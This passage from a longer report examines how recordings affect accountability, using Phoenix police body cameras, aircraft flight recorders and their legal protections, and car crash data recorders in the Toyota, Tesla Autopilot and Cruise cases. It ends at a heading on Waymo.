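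Perceived intent may also matter less in court than in the laboratory. It only weakly predicted whether Turner's participants would indict. In trials over police force, jurors must ask whether a reasonable officer at the scene would have acted the same way (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025, *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*). A juror could decide that an officer fired deliberately and that doing so was reasonable.

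### When officers do not record

Officers in the Phoenix evaluation used their cameras unevenly. The share of incidents they recorded fell by more than two-thirds between May 2013, the first full month, and March 2014. They recorded 47.5% of domestic violence incidents but 6.5% of traffic stops. One officer made 21 usable recordings over the study period and another made 1,079, according to Katz and colleagues.

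The department now records most of its serious incidents. Student reporters at Arizona State University's Howard Center examined its data for *Phoenix police show violent encounters between officers and civilians in edited videos* (Cronkite News, 2025). They found that, since 2021, officers had failed to activate a camera in about one in 25 encounters in which they injured or killed someone. The department found a policy violation in seven of the 348 encounters up to January 2025 that ended in injury or death. The data do not show whether those violations concerned the cameras.

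The lack of a recording can hurt an officer too. In March 2022, Phoenix officer Donnell Lindo shot Adam Vespoli, who was driving away in Lindo's police car. Lindo said he had first ordered Vespoli to stop or get out, but his body camera had reportedly fallen off, and no order is audible on a bus's surveillance video. Vespoli's parents sued, and the case settled. If Lindo did give the order, footage from his camera could have supported his account.

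The Council on Criminal Justice notes that newer cameras can start automatically when an officer leaves the car, draws a gun or comes near a colleague who is recording. Where gaps remain, *Missing Police Body Camera Videos* (2017) proposes that judges exclude partial recordings or draw inferences in favour of the other side.

### Watching the video before giving a statement

Many departments let officers watch their footage before they write a report. Police give two main reasons. Memory is unreliable, so an officer who has seen the video can write a more accurate account. And if an honest officer misremembers a detail, the public may take the mismatch for a lie.

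Anderson and colleagues found some support for the second worry. They gave 1,372 people a report in which an officer said he had shot a man in the leg, believing the man had a knife. They told some participants that the body-camera video showed a knife and others that it did not, but showed no one the video. Of those told that the video supported the report, 18% would find the officer guilty, compared with 46% of those told that it did not. Yet about half of those told of a mismatch thought the most likely explanation was that the officer believed he saw a knife, and about half ranked lying as the least likely.

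A second experiment used real footage of an officer hitting a drunk man with a baton. The researchers added a knife to the written report, but none was visible in the video. When they described the report to viewers as inconsistent with the footage, trust in the report fell further below trust in the video, but the description had no detectable effect on whether viewers wanted the officer charged or convicted. Perhaps people rely less on a reported mismatch when they can watch for themselves. But this experiment had only 208 participants and involved less serious force than the first, which could also explain the different result.

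These results do not show that people punish officers for minor memory errors. The knife was the officer's reason for shooting, so its absence was relevant to whether he had acted properly. A mistake about the order of events or the exact wording of a command might matter much less.

Critics of letting officers watch footage before writing their reports argue that it can change both the report and the officer's memory. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which people who reviewed footage rewrote their reports to include only what the camera had shown. Such a report adds little to the video and may omit things that happened out of shot. Watching first also makes honest officers' reports less convincing, because a match with the footage is stronger evidence if the officer hadn't seen it before writing.

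Participants in both experiments thought it more reasonable for officers to write the report before watching the footage than after. But in the larger experiment, the order had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the officer or whether they would punish him. Officers who watch first can therefore avoid inconsistencies, apparently with little loss of credibility.

For cases involving force or alleged misconduct, the Council on Criminal Justice recommends a compromise in which officers make a statement, watch the video and may then amend what they said. This preserves their original recollection and lets them correct it. A lawyer could still use the first version against them, so the compromise only partly meets the police's concern.

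### Who sees the video, and how much of it

Phoenix police usually publish an edited video within about two weeks of a shooting or other serious incident, but rarely release the full footage with it. The Howard Center's reporters examined 95 of these videos and obtained uncut footage for nine incidents. In six of the nine, the department had cut periods of two to ten minutes in which officers did not give medical aid to someone they had shot. The nine may not be typical, but about one in eight of all 95 videos left out some use of less-lethal force, and in four out of ten a spokesperson's narration muted or drowned out the original sound.

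One video concerned Turrell Clay, an unarmed man whom officers shot with projectiles on a rooftop in January 2025. He died later that day. The edited version showed officers firing but left out footage of Clay with his hands raised. His hands had been visible for a minute and a half before the officer fired.

The department told Cronkite News that its videos are meant to show events "leading up to and including a critical incident", and that victim advocates and bereaved families helped shape the format. Gregg Leslie, who runs a free-speech law clinic at Arizona State University, replied that two minutes when nothing seems to happen can be an important part of the story. He wants departments to release the raw footage.

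Police have reasons not to release all footage immediately. Staff may need to edit it frame by frame to protect bystanders' privacy, which took an average of ten hours per request in Mesa, Arizona, according to Katz and colleagues. Witnesses who watch a published video, like officers who view footage before giving a statement, may also repeat what they saw in it instead of what they remember. These reasons justify finishing interviews and blurring faces before publication, but not waiting for years.

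Delay also gives the department an advantage in court, since injured people and bereaved families may need the footage to sue. The same problem arises when a company controls the data about its own product. Phoenix has a squad for public footage requests, but one employee told the Howard Center it was "four years backlogged". The department said the extended video of Clay's arrest would take two to three years. After the Arizona Republic published extended footage in May 2025, the Howard Center asked again and received it three days later.

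## How do flight recorders serve the pilots who once opposed them?

Flight recorders have shifted suspicion from pilots to aircraft in several major accidents and confirmed pilots' errors in others. Nobody has counted how often each happens, and the selected cases below cannot give a rate. Much of pilots' protection comes from laws that restrict who may hear a recording and what they may use it for.

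### What the two recorders capture

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which saves data such as altitude, airspeed, engine power and control positions several times a second. It also carries a cockpit voice recorder, which saves the pilots' speech, radio calls, alarms and background noise. Some aircraft combine the two in one unit. Manufacturers build the recorders to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and temperatures above 1,000 °C.

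After a crash, investigators align the data and voice recordings by matching events that appear on both. For example, when a pilot presses the button to transmit by radio, the data recorder logs the press and the voice recorder picks up the words. Investigators can then tell whether a pilot remarked on a problem before or after the aircraft began to roll. They also listen for sounds such as the click of a switch or a change in engine noise.

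Even together, the recorders may not show who did what. The data can show that a switch changed position but not who moved it, or whether anyone did, and a pilot may act without speaking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has recommended cockpit cameras since 2000 to capture this missing information. US pilots' unions have opposed them.

### Why pilots objected

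David Warren, a fuel chemist at an Australian government laboratory, proposed recording cockpit speech in 1954, after several de Havilland Comet airliners had crashed with no survivors. According to Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder*, the air force predicted that the device "would yield more expletives than explanations". The pilots' federation declared that no plane would take off in Australia "with Big Brother listening". AOPA, an American pilots' association, reports that the federation also called it a "snooping device".

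Warren had expected this. The 1954 memo, quoted in Jeremy Sear's history *The ARL Black Box Flight Recorder*, proposed a loop of steel wire that would hold only about two minutes of speech. After a safe landing, recording during the taxi to the terminal would erase everything the crew had said in the air. Warren later argued against a rival photographic recorder on similar grounds, warning of the psychological effect on pilots of an "all-seeing eye recording every slight error for later criticism".

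Pilots began flying with recorders because they were required to, not because they had come to see the benefits. In 1960 a Fokker Friendship crashed into the sea near Mackay in Queensland, killing everyone aboard, and the judge leading the inquiry announced that Australian aircraft must carry voice and data recorders. Australia became the first country to require voice recording. Four decades later, Sear noted that pilots still did not want constant scrutiny at work.

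Keeping only a short recording protects pilots' privacy, but it can also erase useful evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time to save the recording. The crew had landed safely, so the lost audio might well have shown how capably they handled the emergency.

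### When the data pointed to the aircraft

On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427 rolled left and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. The Boeing 737 had just flown through the wake of another aircraft, and its movements implied that the rudder had then swung fully to the left. But its data recorder saved only about a dozen measurements, which didn't include the positions of the rudder or the pedals. Boeing argued that a startled pilot could have pressed the left pedal and held it down.

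The NTSB took four and a half years to reach a different conclusion. In 1999 it reported that a valve in the rudder's hydraulic control unit had most likely jammed, making the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. Investigators ran computer simulations to find rudder movements that matched the recorded flight path. The first officer's grunts on the voice recording suggested he was straining against a pedal. Tests showed that the valve could jam and reverse. The pilots of another 737, Eastwind flight 517, had survived a similar upset in 1996 and could describe it. In 2001 the board also attributed a 1991 crash in Colorado Springs to a rudder reversal, having originally found no definite cause.

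The recorder data alone therefore did not clear the crew. A record of pedal position could have settled much of the dispute within weeks, for or against the crew. In 1997 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to record many more measurements, up to 88 on newly built aircraft.

Flight recorders were capturing much richer data by the time two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both cases, the data showed a false reading from one of the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Lion Air recorder logged more than 20 of these automatic commands and the captain's repeated efforts to counter them.

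After Indonesia's preliminary report, Boeing pointed out that an existing procedure could stop such movements and that the crew on the aircraft's previous flight had used it. That suggested the pilots should have coped, but the recorded data made it hard to blame them alone. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash. The pilots were not fully exonerated, though. Indonesian investigators listed the crew's handling of the emergency among nine contributing factors, and the NTSB complained that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the pilots' performance.

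### When the data pointed to the crew

Flight recorders can also discredit a favourable account of a pilot, as they did after TransAsia flight 235 crashed into a river in Taipei in February 2015, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. Many people praised the captain for apparently steering clear of apartment buildings. Within days, investigators announced that the data showed the right engine had lost power and the crew had then shut down the left one, which was working. The voice recorder had captured the captain saying, "wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle." Without the recorders, the favourable account might have survived, although the data also confirmed that a mechanical fault had started the emergency.

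Recorders can also stop before the critical moment. SilkAir flight 185, a Boeing 737, dived into an Indonesian river in December 1997, killing all 104 people on board. Its voice recorder had stopped several minutes before the dive, and its data recorder stopped shortly before the aircraft left its cruising altitude. Indonesia's investigators could not determine the cause, while the NTSB believed that a pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury, which did not hear the NTSB's conclusion, blamed a defective rudder valve and found its manufacturer liable. Without a recording of the dive, the investigators and the jury could reach different conclusions.

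### The partial release from Air India 171

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed less than a minute after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. A month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report. Fortune (2025) reported that the two switches controlling fuel to the engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart, but that the bureau did not offer conclusions or assign blame.

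The bureau paraphrased one exchange from the voice recorder and published no transcript. In it, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not, according to OPB's *Preliminary report says fuel switches were cut off* (2025). The bureau did not say which pilot asked.

People have interpreted this fragment in opposite ways. Stewarts, a law firm handling claims over the crash, concluded that neither pilot had deliberately moved the switches and noted that both switches were in the "run" position in the wreckage. But the recorder data showed that both had returned to "run" before impact, so their final position isn't evidence of how they first moved. Air Data News relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said the audio suggested that a pilot might have cut the fuel by hand. A pilot who denied moving the switches could have been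 telling the truth, lying, or unaware of having moved them.

Pilots were among those who wanted more of the recording. According to Rediff's *AI Crash Report Raises More Questions* (2025), they asked why the bureau had left out the full transcript and who had questioned whom. South First (2025) reported that an Indian pilots' association objected to secrecy, leaks and what it saw as a presumption of pilot error. According to Deccan Herald, the international pilots' federation said the report raised many questions without answering them, and asked everyone not to speculate.

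The dispute then reached India's Supreme Court, where Captain Sumeet Sabharwal's father and the Federation of Indian Pilots petitioned for an independent inquiry under a retired judge (Roy, *Air India crash probe nearing completion*). A safety organisation filed a separate petition. In July 2026 the AAIB opposed the petitioners' request for the cockpit recordings, citing an "absolute statutory prohibition" on public disclosure (Yadav, *Air India crash report likely in Oct*). By then the bureau had prepared a transcript and conducted a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind. The filing did not identify the person examined (CNA, *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews*, 2026).

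Bereaved families also asked for the raw data. Romin Vahora, who lost three relatives, asked why the bureau had released part of the conversation if it considered such material confidential, and whether it had meant to "shift the blame onto the pilots". The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026) also quotes his worry about relying on a summary: "what guarantee do we have that it is accurate?" According to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026), the bureau's position is that an accident investigation exists only to improve safety and does not apportion blame.

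In late July the government promised that in early October it would give the court a draft final report in a sealed cover (The Pioneer, *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed*, 2026). In August the pilots' federation asked to meet investigators about the simulator tests and flight data (Prokerala, *AI-171 crash probe*, 2026). On 18 November the government told the court that the investigation was in its final stages, but the final report was still not public (Mohanty, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*, 2026). The government asked for two to three more weeks, and the court postponed the case for two weeks.

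A partial release can be worse for a pilot than full disclosure or none. It gives the public a reason to suspect the crew while withholding context that might clear them or confirm the suspicion. In this case, confidentiality meant partly to protect pilots has kept a dead captain's father from checking the evidence. The AAIB may have had good reason to publish the switch movements quickly, since other airlines needed to know, but that does not explain why it paraphrased the exchange without identifying the speakers.

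### The legal bargain

The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex, and countries apply it through their own laws. The table compares its protections with the main American ones.

| Rule | Restriction | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 13, paragraph 5.12 | Investigating states may not release cockpit recordings, transcripts or witness statements for purposes other than accident investigation | A designated authority may allow release or use if the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations |
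| 49 U.S.C. 1114(c) | The NTSB may not publish cockpit voice or video recordings | It must publish the parts of a transcript that it considers relevant |
| 49 U.S.C. 1154(a) | Parties to a lawsuit may not use discovery to obtain the recording or unpublished parts of the transcript | A judge may allow it where a fair trial requires it |
| 49 U.S.C. 1154(b) | Parties may not use the NTSB's accident report in a lawsuit for damages | NTSB regulations still allow its staff's factual reports |
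| 14 CFR 13.401 | The FAA may not use data from an approved routine monitoring programme to punish the airline or its employees | Criminal or deliberate acts |

Annex 13 also requires states to keep cockpit audio from the public, the rule India's bureau calls absolute. It is less strict about transcripts. Investigators may include relevant parts in their final report, and a state may release more after weighing the benefits against the harm.

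American law gives litigants only limited access to cockpit recordings. The NTSB must publish the relevant transcript when it holds a public hearing or, if there is none, when it releases most of its other factual reports. If litigants seek more, a judge reviews the material privately and must first decide whether the published transcript is enough for a fair trial. If it is not, the judge may allow access to more of the transcript, and to the audio only if the transcript is still inadequate. A protective order then limits the material to people who need it for the case.

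These special limits cover voices and images, not the measurements from a flight data recorder, which the NTSB routinely publishes. The flight data that did most to help the 737 MAX pilots was therefore the kind of evidence American law restricts least. The audio is the main risk to pilots' privacy, and a separate regulation, 14 CFR 121.359, bars the FAA from using airlines' cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences.

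### What happened when airlines promised not to punish

Most pilots never have an accident, so routine monitoring affects far more of them than crash investigations do. Airlines copy data from ordinary flights, and software flags events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. Analysts usually don't see the crew's names. If they need to know more, a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union, can identify the crew and speak to them in confidence. In the United States these programmes are called flight operational quality assurance, or FOQA.

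In its 2001 rule, the FAA promised not to use this data for enforcement if it had approved the airline's programme and the airline shared aggregate data with it. The promise does not cover criminal or deliberate acts, and the FAA can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere. The promise also binds only the FAA, so an airline can discipline its pilots unless a union agreement forbids it.

Participation grew after the rule introduced protections. The US General Accounting Office found four American airlines with such programmes in 1997, during an FAA trial. By the mid-2010s, more than 40 airlines were taking part in a shared FAA safety analysis programme that draws on flight data and staff reports. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the rule was not the only cause of the growth. Recording and analysis also became cheaper, and the FAA pressed airlines to join after a fatal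 crash near Buffalo in 2009.

In 2001, Denmark passed a law giving air traffic controllers and pilots confidentiality and protection from punishment when they reported incidents. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group. Most of the additional reports must have described events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, because the number of incidents cannot have grown 60-fold in a year. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so the protections don't explain the whole increase.

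People can also stop reporting when they doubt they will be protected. American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed in 2008, even though the FAA had not changed its own promise of protection. The company and the union had failed to agree on how far a report should shield a pilot from company discipline.

The longest-running American scheme gives people a direct incentive to report. NASA has collected more than two million confidential reports of aviation incidents since 1976. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and meets some other conditions. Some pilots surely file to protect themselves from penalties, so the number of reports is an imperfect measure of candour, though the information may still be useful.

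### Is it the recording or the limits that protect pilots?

Even without the legal limits, the flight data would have shown MCAS pushing the nose down and the TransAsia crew shutting down the wrong engine. But pilots on routine flights would be much worse off, because their airline records small errors that nobody would otherwise have noticed. As in the first section's setting where unproved complaints lapse, more evidence would mean more penalties unless conduct improved or the authority agreed not to punish.

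A crash that kills the crew is closer to the opposite case. The pilots cannot give their account, while the manufacturer can hire experts to give its own, and an unexplained accident may damage the pilots' reputations indefinitely. The recording itself can protect them in this case. Aviation therefore supports the claim that records protect people, but it does not show that recording alone will do so. That limit matters for proposals to fit AI systems with "flight recorders".

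The main objection to limits on access to recordings is that they keep evidence from victims. Families may need a recording to show that an airline trained its crew badly, or to check an official account they distrust. The agency that holds the recording may belong to the same government that regulates the airline. A rule that protects pilots from embarrassment can therefore also protect companies and regulators from liability.

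Defenders reply that families lose less than it seems. In the United States, families can use the published transcript, the flight data and the staff's factual reports, and can ask a judge for the rest. Defenders also argue that confidentiality makes flying safer for everyone, because pilots would admit fewer mistakes if they expected lawyers and reporters to study their reports, and airlines would then miss warnings that could prevent a crash.

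This argument about candour is strong for voluntary reports, as the Danish figures suggest, but weaker for crash recorders, which airlines must legally carry whether or not their pilots approve. Pilots might speak less freely in the cockpit if they expected publication, but that is a smaller loss than a report never being filed. The stronger reason to keep cockpit audio private is the dignity of people recorded in their last moments. Releasing a transcript instead, or giving the families' lawyers confidential access, would largely respect that.

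Courts have not always protected pilots' voluntary safety reports from disclosure either. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida gave such reports a qualified privilege. After a Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, another federal court refused to recognise that privilege and allowed the victims' families to obtain similar reports. The FAA had promised not to punish the pilots who filed them, but it could not bind a court to that promise.

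## What happened when cars began recording their own crashes?

Car makers have more control over crash evidence than pilots had, because the same company builds the car, designs its recorder and often stores the data. This makes car crash cases the closest precedent for AI developers. The data has helped manufacturers when it showed that a driver never braked. But Tesla and Cruise, a driverless taxi company, got into trouble for failing to produce or explain recordings that were partly in their favour.

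### What a car saves and who can read it

An event data recorder is a small memory device, usually inside the unit that controls the airbags. It continually replaces old data with new, keeping only the last few seconds, and saves those permanently when the car crashes. Hard braking alone does not trigger it, and it records no sound or pictures.

In 2006, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, issued 49 CFR Part 563. The rule doesn't require cars to have crash recorders, but any recorder in an ordinary passenger car must save the same 15 items. These include the car's speed, the accelerator or throttle position, whether the brake was on, whether the driver wore a seat belt and how sharply the crash changed the car's speed. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a compliant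 recorder.

The original rule requires recorders to store speed, accelerator and brake data for the five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. A car at 60 mph covers 44 feet between readings. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that a five-second record missed the start of the driver's steering response in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. In 2024 NHTSA therefore extended the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second. Manufacturers objected that they would need more memory and backup power, and their trade association warned that the 2027 deadline might force some manufacturers to disable recorders. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the change will now phase in between September 2028 and September 2031.

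None of the 15 items shows whether driver-assistance software was steering. In comments on the 2026 rule, a group from the engineering association IEEE called for a recorder that distinguishes human from machine driving. Until cars have one, investigators may need the much larger logs, such as Tesla's crash "snapshot", that connected cars send to their makers.

| | Event data recorder | Tesla's crash snapshot |
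|---|---|---|
| Contents | 15 required items, mostly about speed, pedals, belts and airbags | Camera video, driver-assistance data and the recorder's own data |
| Location | In the car | On Tesla's servers; the car marks its own copy for deletion |
| Who can read it | Anyone with legal access and a tool that the maker must sell | Tesla, unless an expert recovers the car's copy |

A 2015 federal law makes the recorder's data the property of the car's owner or lessee. This ownership does not extend to a log on a manufacturer's server, so a crash victim may need the company's cooperation or a court order to see it.

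### Toyota and the drivers who said they were braking

In August 2009 a Lexus with a trapped accelerator pedal crashed near San Diego, killing an off-duty police officer and three relatives. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Other drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither fault seemed to explain. Many people suspected the electronics that had replaced the cable between pedal and engine.

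NHTSA could not yet read Toyota's recorders. Toyota maintained that it had only one prototype reader in North America until early 2010. It then began supplying more, including some to NHTSA. From March to August that year, investigators inspected 58 vehicles after reports of unintended acceleration. NHTSA (2011) sorted them into four groups.

| Finding | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| The driver pressed the wrong pedal, or both pedals | 39 |
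| The incident was not unintended acceleration | 12 |
| The recorder had no usable data | 6 |
| A floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |

In 29 of the 39 pedal errors, the recorder showed no braking. In six more, the driver braked no earlier than about a second before impact. Most of these crashes happened at low speed in places such as car parks, and 24 of the 39 drivers were 65 or older.

Two of the inspections show how the data could support or contradict a driver's account. A man in his thirties was parking a Camry when it lunged into a hair salon, and he said his foot had been on the brake. Another man said his Lexus kept going on a motorway exit even when he pressed the brake with both feet.

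| Seconds before impact | Camry speed (mph) | Camry brake | Camry accelerator (volts) | Lexus speed (mph) | Lexus brake | Lexus accelerator (volts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | Off | 0.86 | 63.4 | On | 2.89 |
| 4 | 3.7 | Off | 0.82 | 57.2 | On | 2.89 |
| 3 | 3.7 | Off | 0.98 | 52.2 | On | 2.89 |
| 2 | 9.9 | Off | 0.78 | 51.0 | On | 2.93 |
| 1 | 13.7 | Off | 3.71 | 51.0 | On | 2.93 |
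| Impact | 19.9 | Off | 1.37 | 47.2 | On | 2.93 |

The Camry's driver had pressed the accelerator hard and, as far as the sensors could tell, never touched the brake. The Lexus driver had braked throughout, while the accelerator barely moved. Dirt marks in the Lexus showed that someone had laid a second floor mat over the first, where it could trap the pedal.

The gaps between readings still leave some doubt. The Camry gained 6 mph between three and two seconds before impact, although the accelerator pedal was close to its released position at both readings. The driver may have pressed and released it in between, but the recorded data cannot confirm that.

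NHTSA tested whether an electronic fault could corrupt the record as well as the throttle. It compared recorder data with readings from independent instruments on a test track and with the physical evidence from each crash, and found no conflict serious enough to undermine the data.

The 58 vehicles were not a random sample. NHTSA looked for recent crashes that its staff could reach, in models that saved pre-crash data. The cars had to be damaged enough to trigger the recorder but not destroyed. The agency found 6,687 complaints since 2000 that probably concerned unintended acceleration, but only 579 were about crashes in Toyotas with suitable recorders. The results are good evidence that many drivers pressed the wrong pedal, but they cannot show what share of all the complaints had that cause.

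NASA engineers separately examined the electronics and software and found "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. NASA cautioned that not finding such a fault did not prove that none could occur. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to see how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

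The findings helped Toyota mainly because they came from outside the company. Toyota gave similar explanations, citing more than 4,000 of its own inspections, but it had an obvious interest in the result. When officials gave Congress the preliminary findings in August 2010, the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota data recorders reveal no new causes of sudden acceleration* (2010) reported that the data pointed to no defects beyond those Toyota had already acknowledged.

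### Why the data did not end Toyota's troubles

In September 2007, a 2005 Camry sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma and crashed into an embankment. The crash badly injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. But Camry recorders didn't save pre-crash data until model year 2007, so nobody could check Toyota's claim against a recording.

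Bookout's lawyers pointed to long skid marks as evidence that she had tried to stop. Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied Toyota's source code, testified that a memory error could shut down part of the program and leave the throttle open. He also testified that NASA had relied on incorrect information about the car's protection against such errors. He could show that the failure was possible, but not that it had happened in Bookout's car.

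In October 2013 the Bookout jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over a fatal crash in a 2006 Camry, another car too old to have recorded the driver's use of the pedals. Although the arguments differed, a pedal record could have resolved an important point in both cases. After the Bookout verdict, Toyota began negotiating to settle hundreds of other claims.

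In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a federal criminal charge of wire fraud. It admitted misleading consumers about trapped and sticking pedals, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms. Because the charge concerned what Toyota had known and said about those two mechanical faults, evidence that other drivers had pressed the wrong pedal was no defence.

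### Tesla and the data it said it did not have

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

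Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent a snapshot of its data to Tesla, received an automatic acknowledgement, and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), a hostile account drawn from the trial transcripts, reports that a Tesla lawyer later told a police investigator what to ask for in a written request. The investigator did so but did not receive the snapshot.

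Angulo and the Benavides family settled with McGee and sued Tesla, which argued that McGee was entirely to blame. From May 2023 the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and a video showing what the car's software had detected. Tesla handed over camera footage and some logs but said it had no snapshot. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the snapshot and evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that it had held the data all along, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

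Tesla normally indexes each snapshot under one number for the car's Autopilot computer and another for the trip. The company said it could find neither number for this crash, and so concluded that the car had never sent the data. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, admitted that Tesla had been "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. However, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

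The plaintiffs asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to rule against Tesla without a trial or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Bloom did neither, finding insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. But she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data.

### What the recovered data showed

Both sides used the snapshot at trial. In the reconstructed video, the car detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also said that other log data would show the radar had detected the parked SUV when it was more than 350 feet, or almost four seconds, away.

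Even hard braking from 62 mph takes about 160 feet, so from 170 feet the car would have had to brake almost at once. From 350 feet, there might have been enough time to warn McGee and for McGee to stop. Electrek reported that the data contained no urgent warning to take over and that the car's map marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted.

Smith told jurors that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" to Tesla because it showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Tesla's supporters also stress that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The data could therefore support findings both that McGee drove recklessly and that Tesla should have designed the system to limit the danger.

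In August 2025 the jury made both findings and put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the approximately $129 million in compensation was roughly $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

Blaming the driver had partly worked, since the jury assigned McGee most of the fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that the victims were bystanders. If McGee himself had sued, he would have recovered nothing in most states because he was mostly at fault.

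Nobody can tell how much the missing data influenced the verdict. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a "significant impact". Tesla called it an "irrelevant issue" in its request for a new trial. Jurors had also heard about earlier crashes and about claims that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, and either might have led them to award punitive damages.

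Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

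Business groups also supported Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that punishing a company for leaving out further safety features will discourage it from offering any. The Chamber's case page still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

In October 2025 a Florida state judge also penalised Tesla in a separate fatal crash case for repeatedly failing to produce vehicle-testing documents. Tesla finally produced them in a format that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs", according to *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025).

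### How Cruise explained its video

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The start of the recording helped Cruise because it showed that another driver had hit the woman first. Cruise showed journalists footage that ended before its car dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had also failed to show or mention the dragging when it first met officials. Cruise replied that it had played them the full video.

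Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video during some meetings with officials. Cruise employees at those meetings knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they planned to rely on the video to show it. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its hostility towards regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to mislead them.

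Cruise's written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging as well. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing permission to operate mattered far more. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company then halted driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned the next month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

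California suspended Cruise both for poor disclosure and because it judged the cars unsafe. A car dragging an injured person would have alarmed regulators even if Cruise had explained everything at the first meeting. But a full explanation would have let Cruise argue about a single software failure without also having to defend its honesty.

### How Waymo used its data

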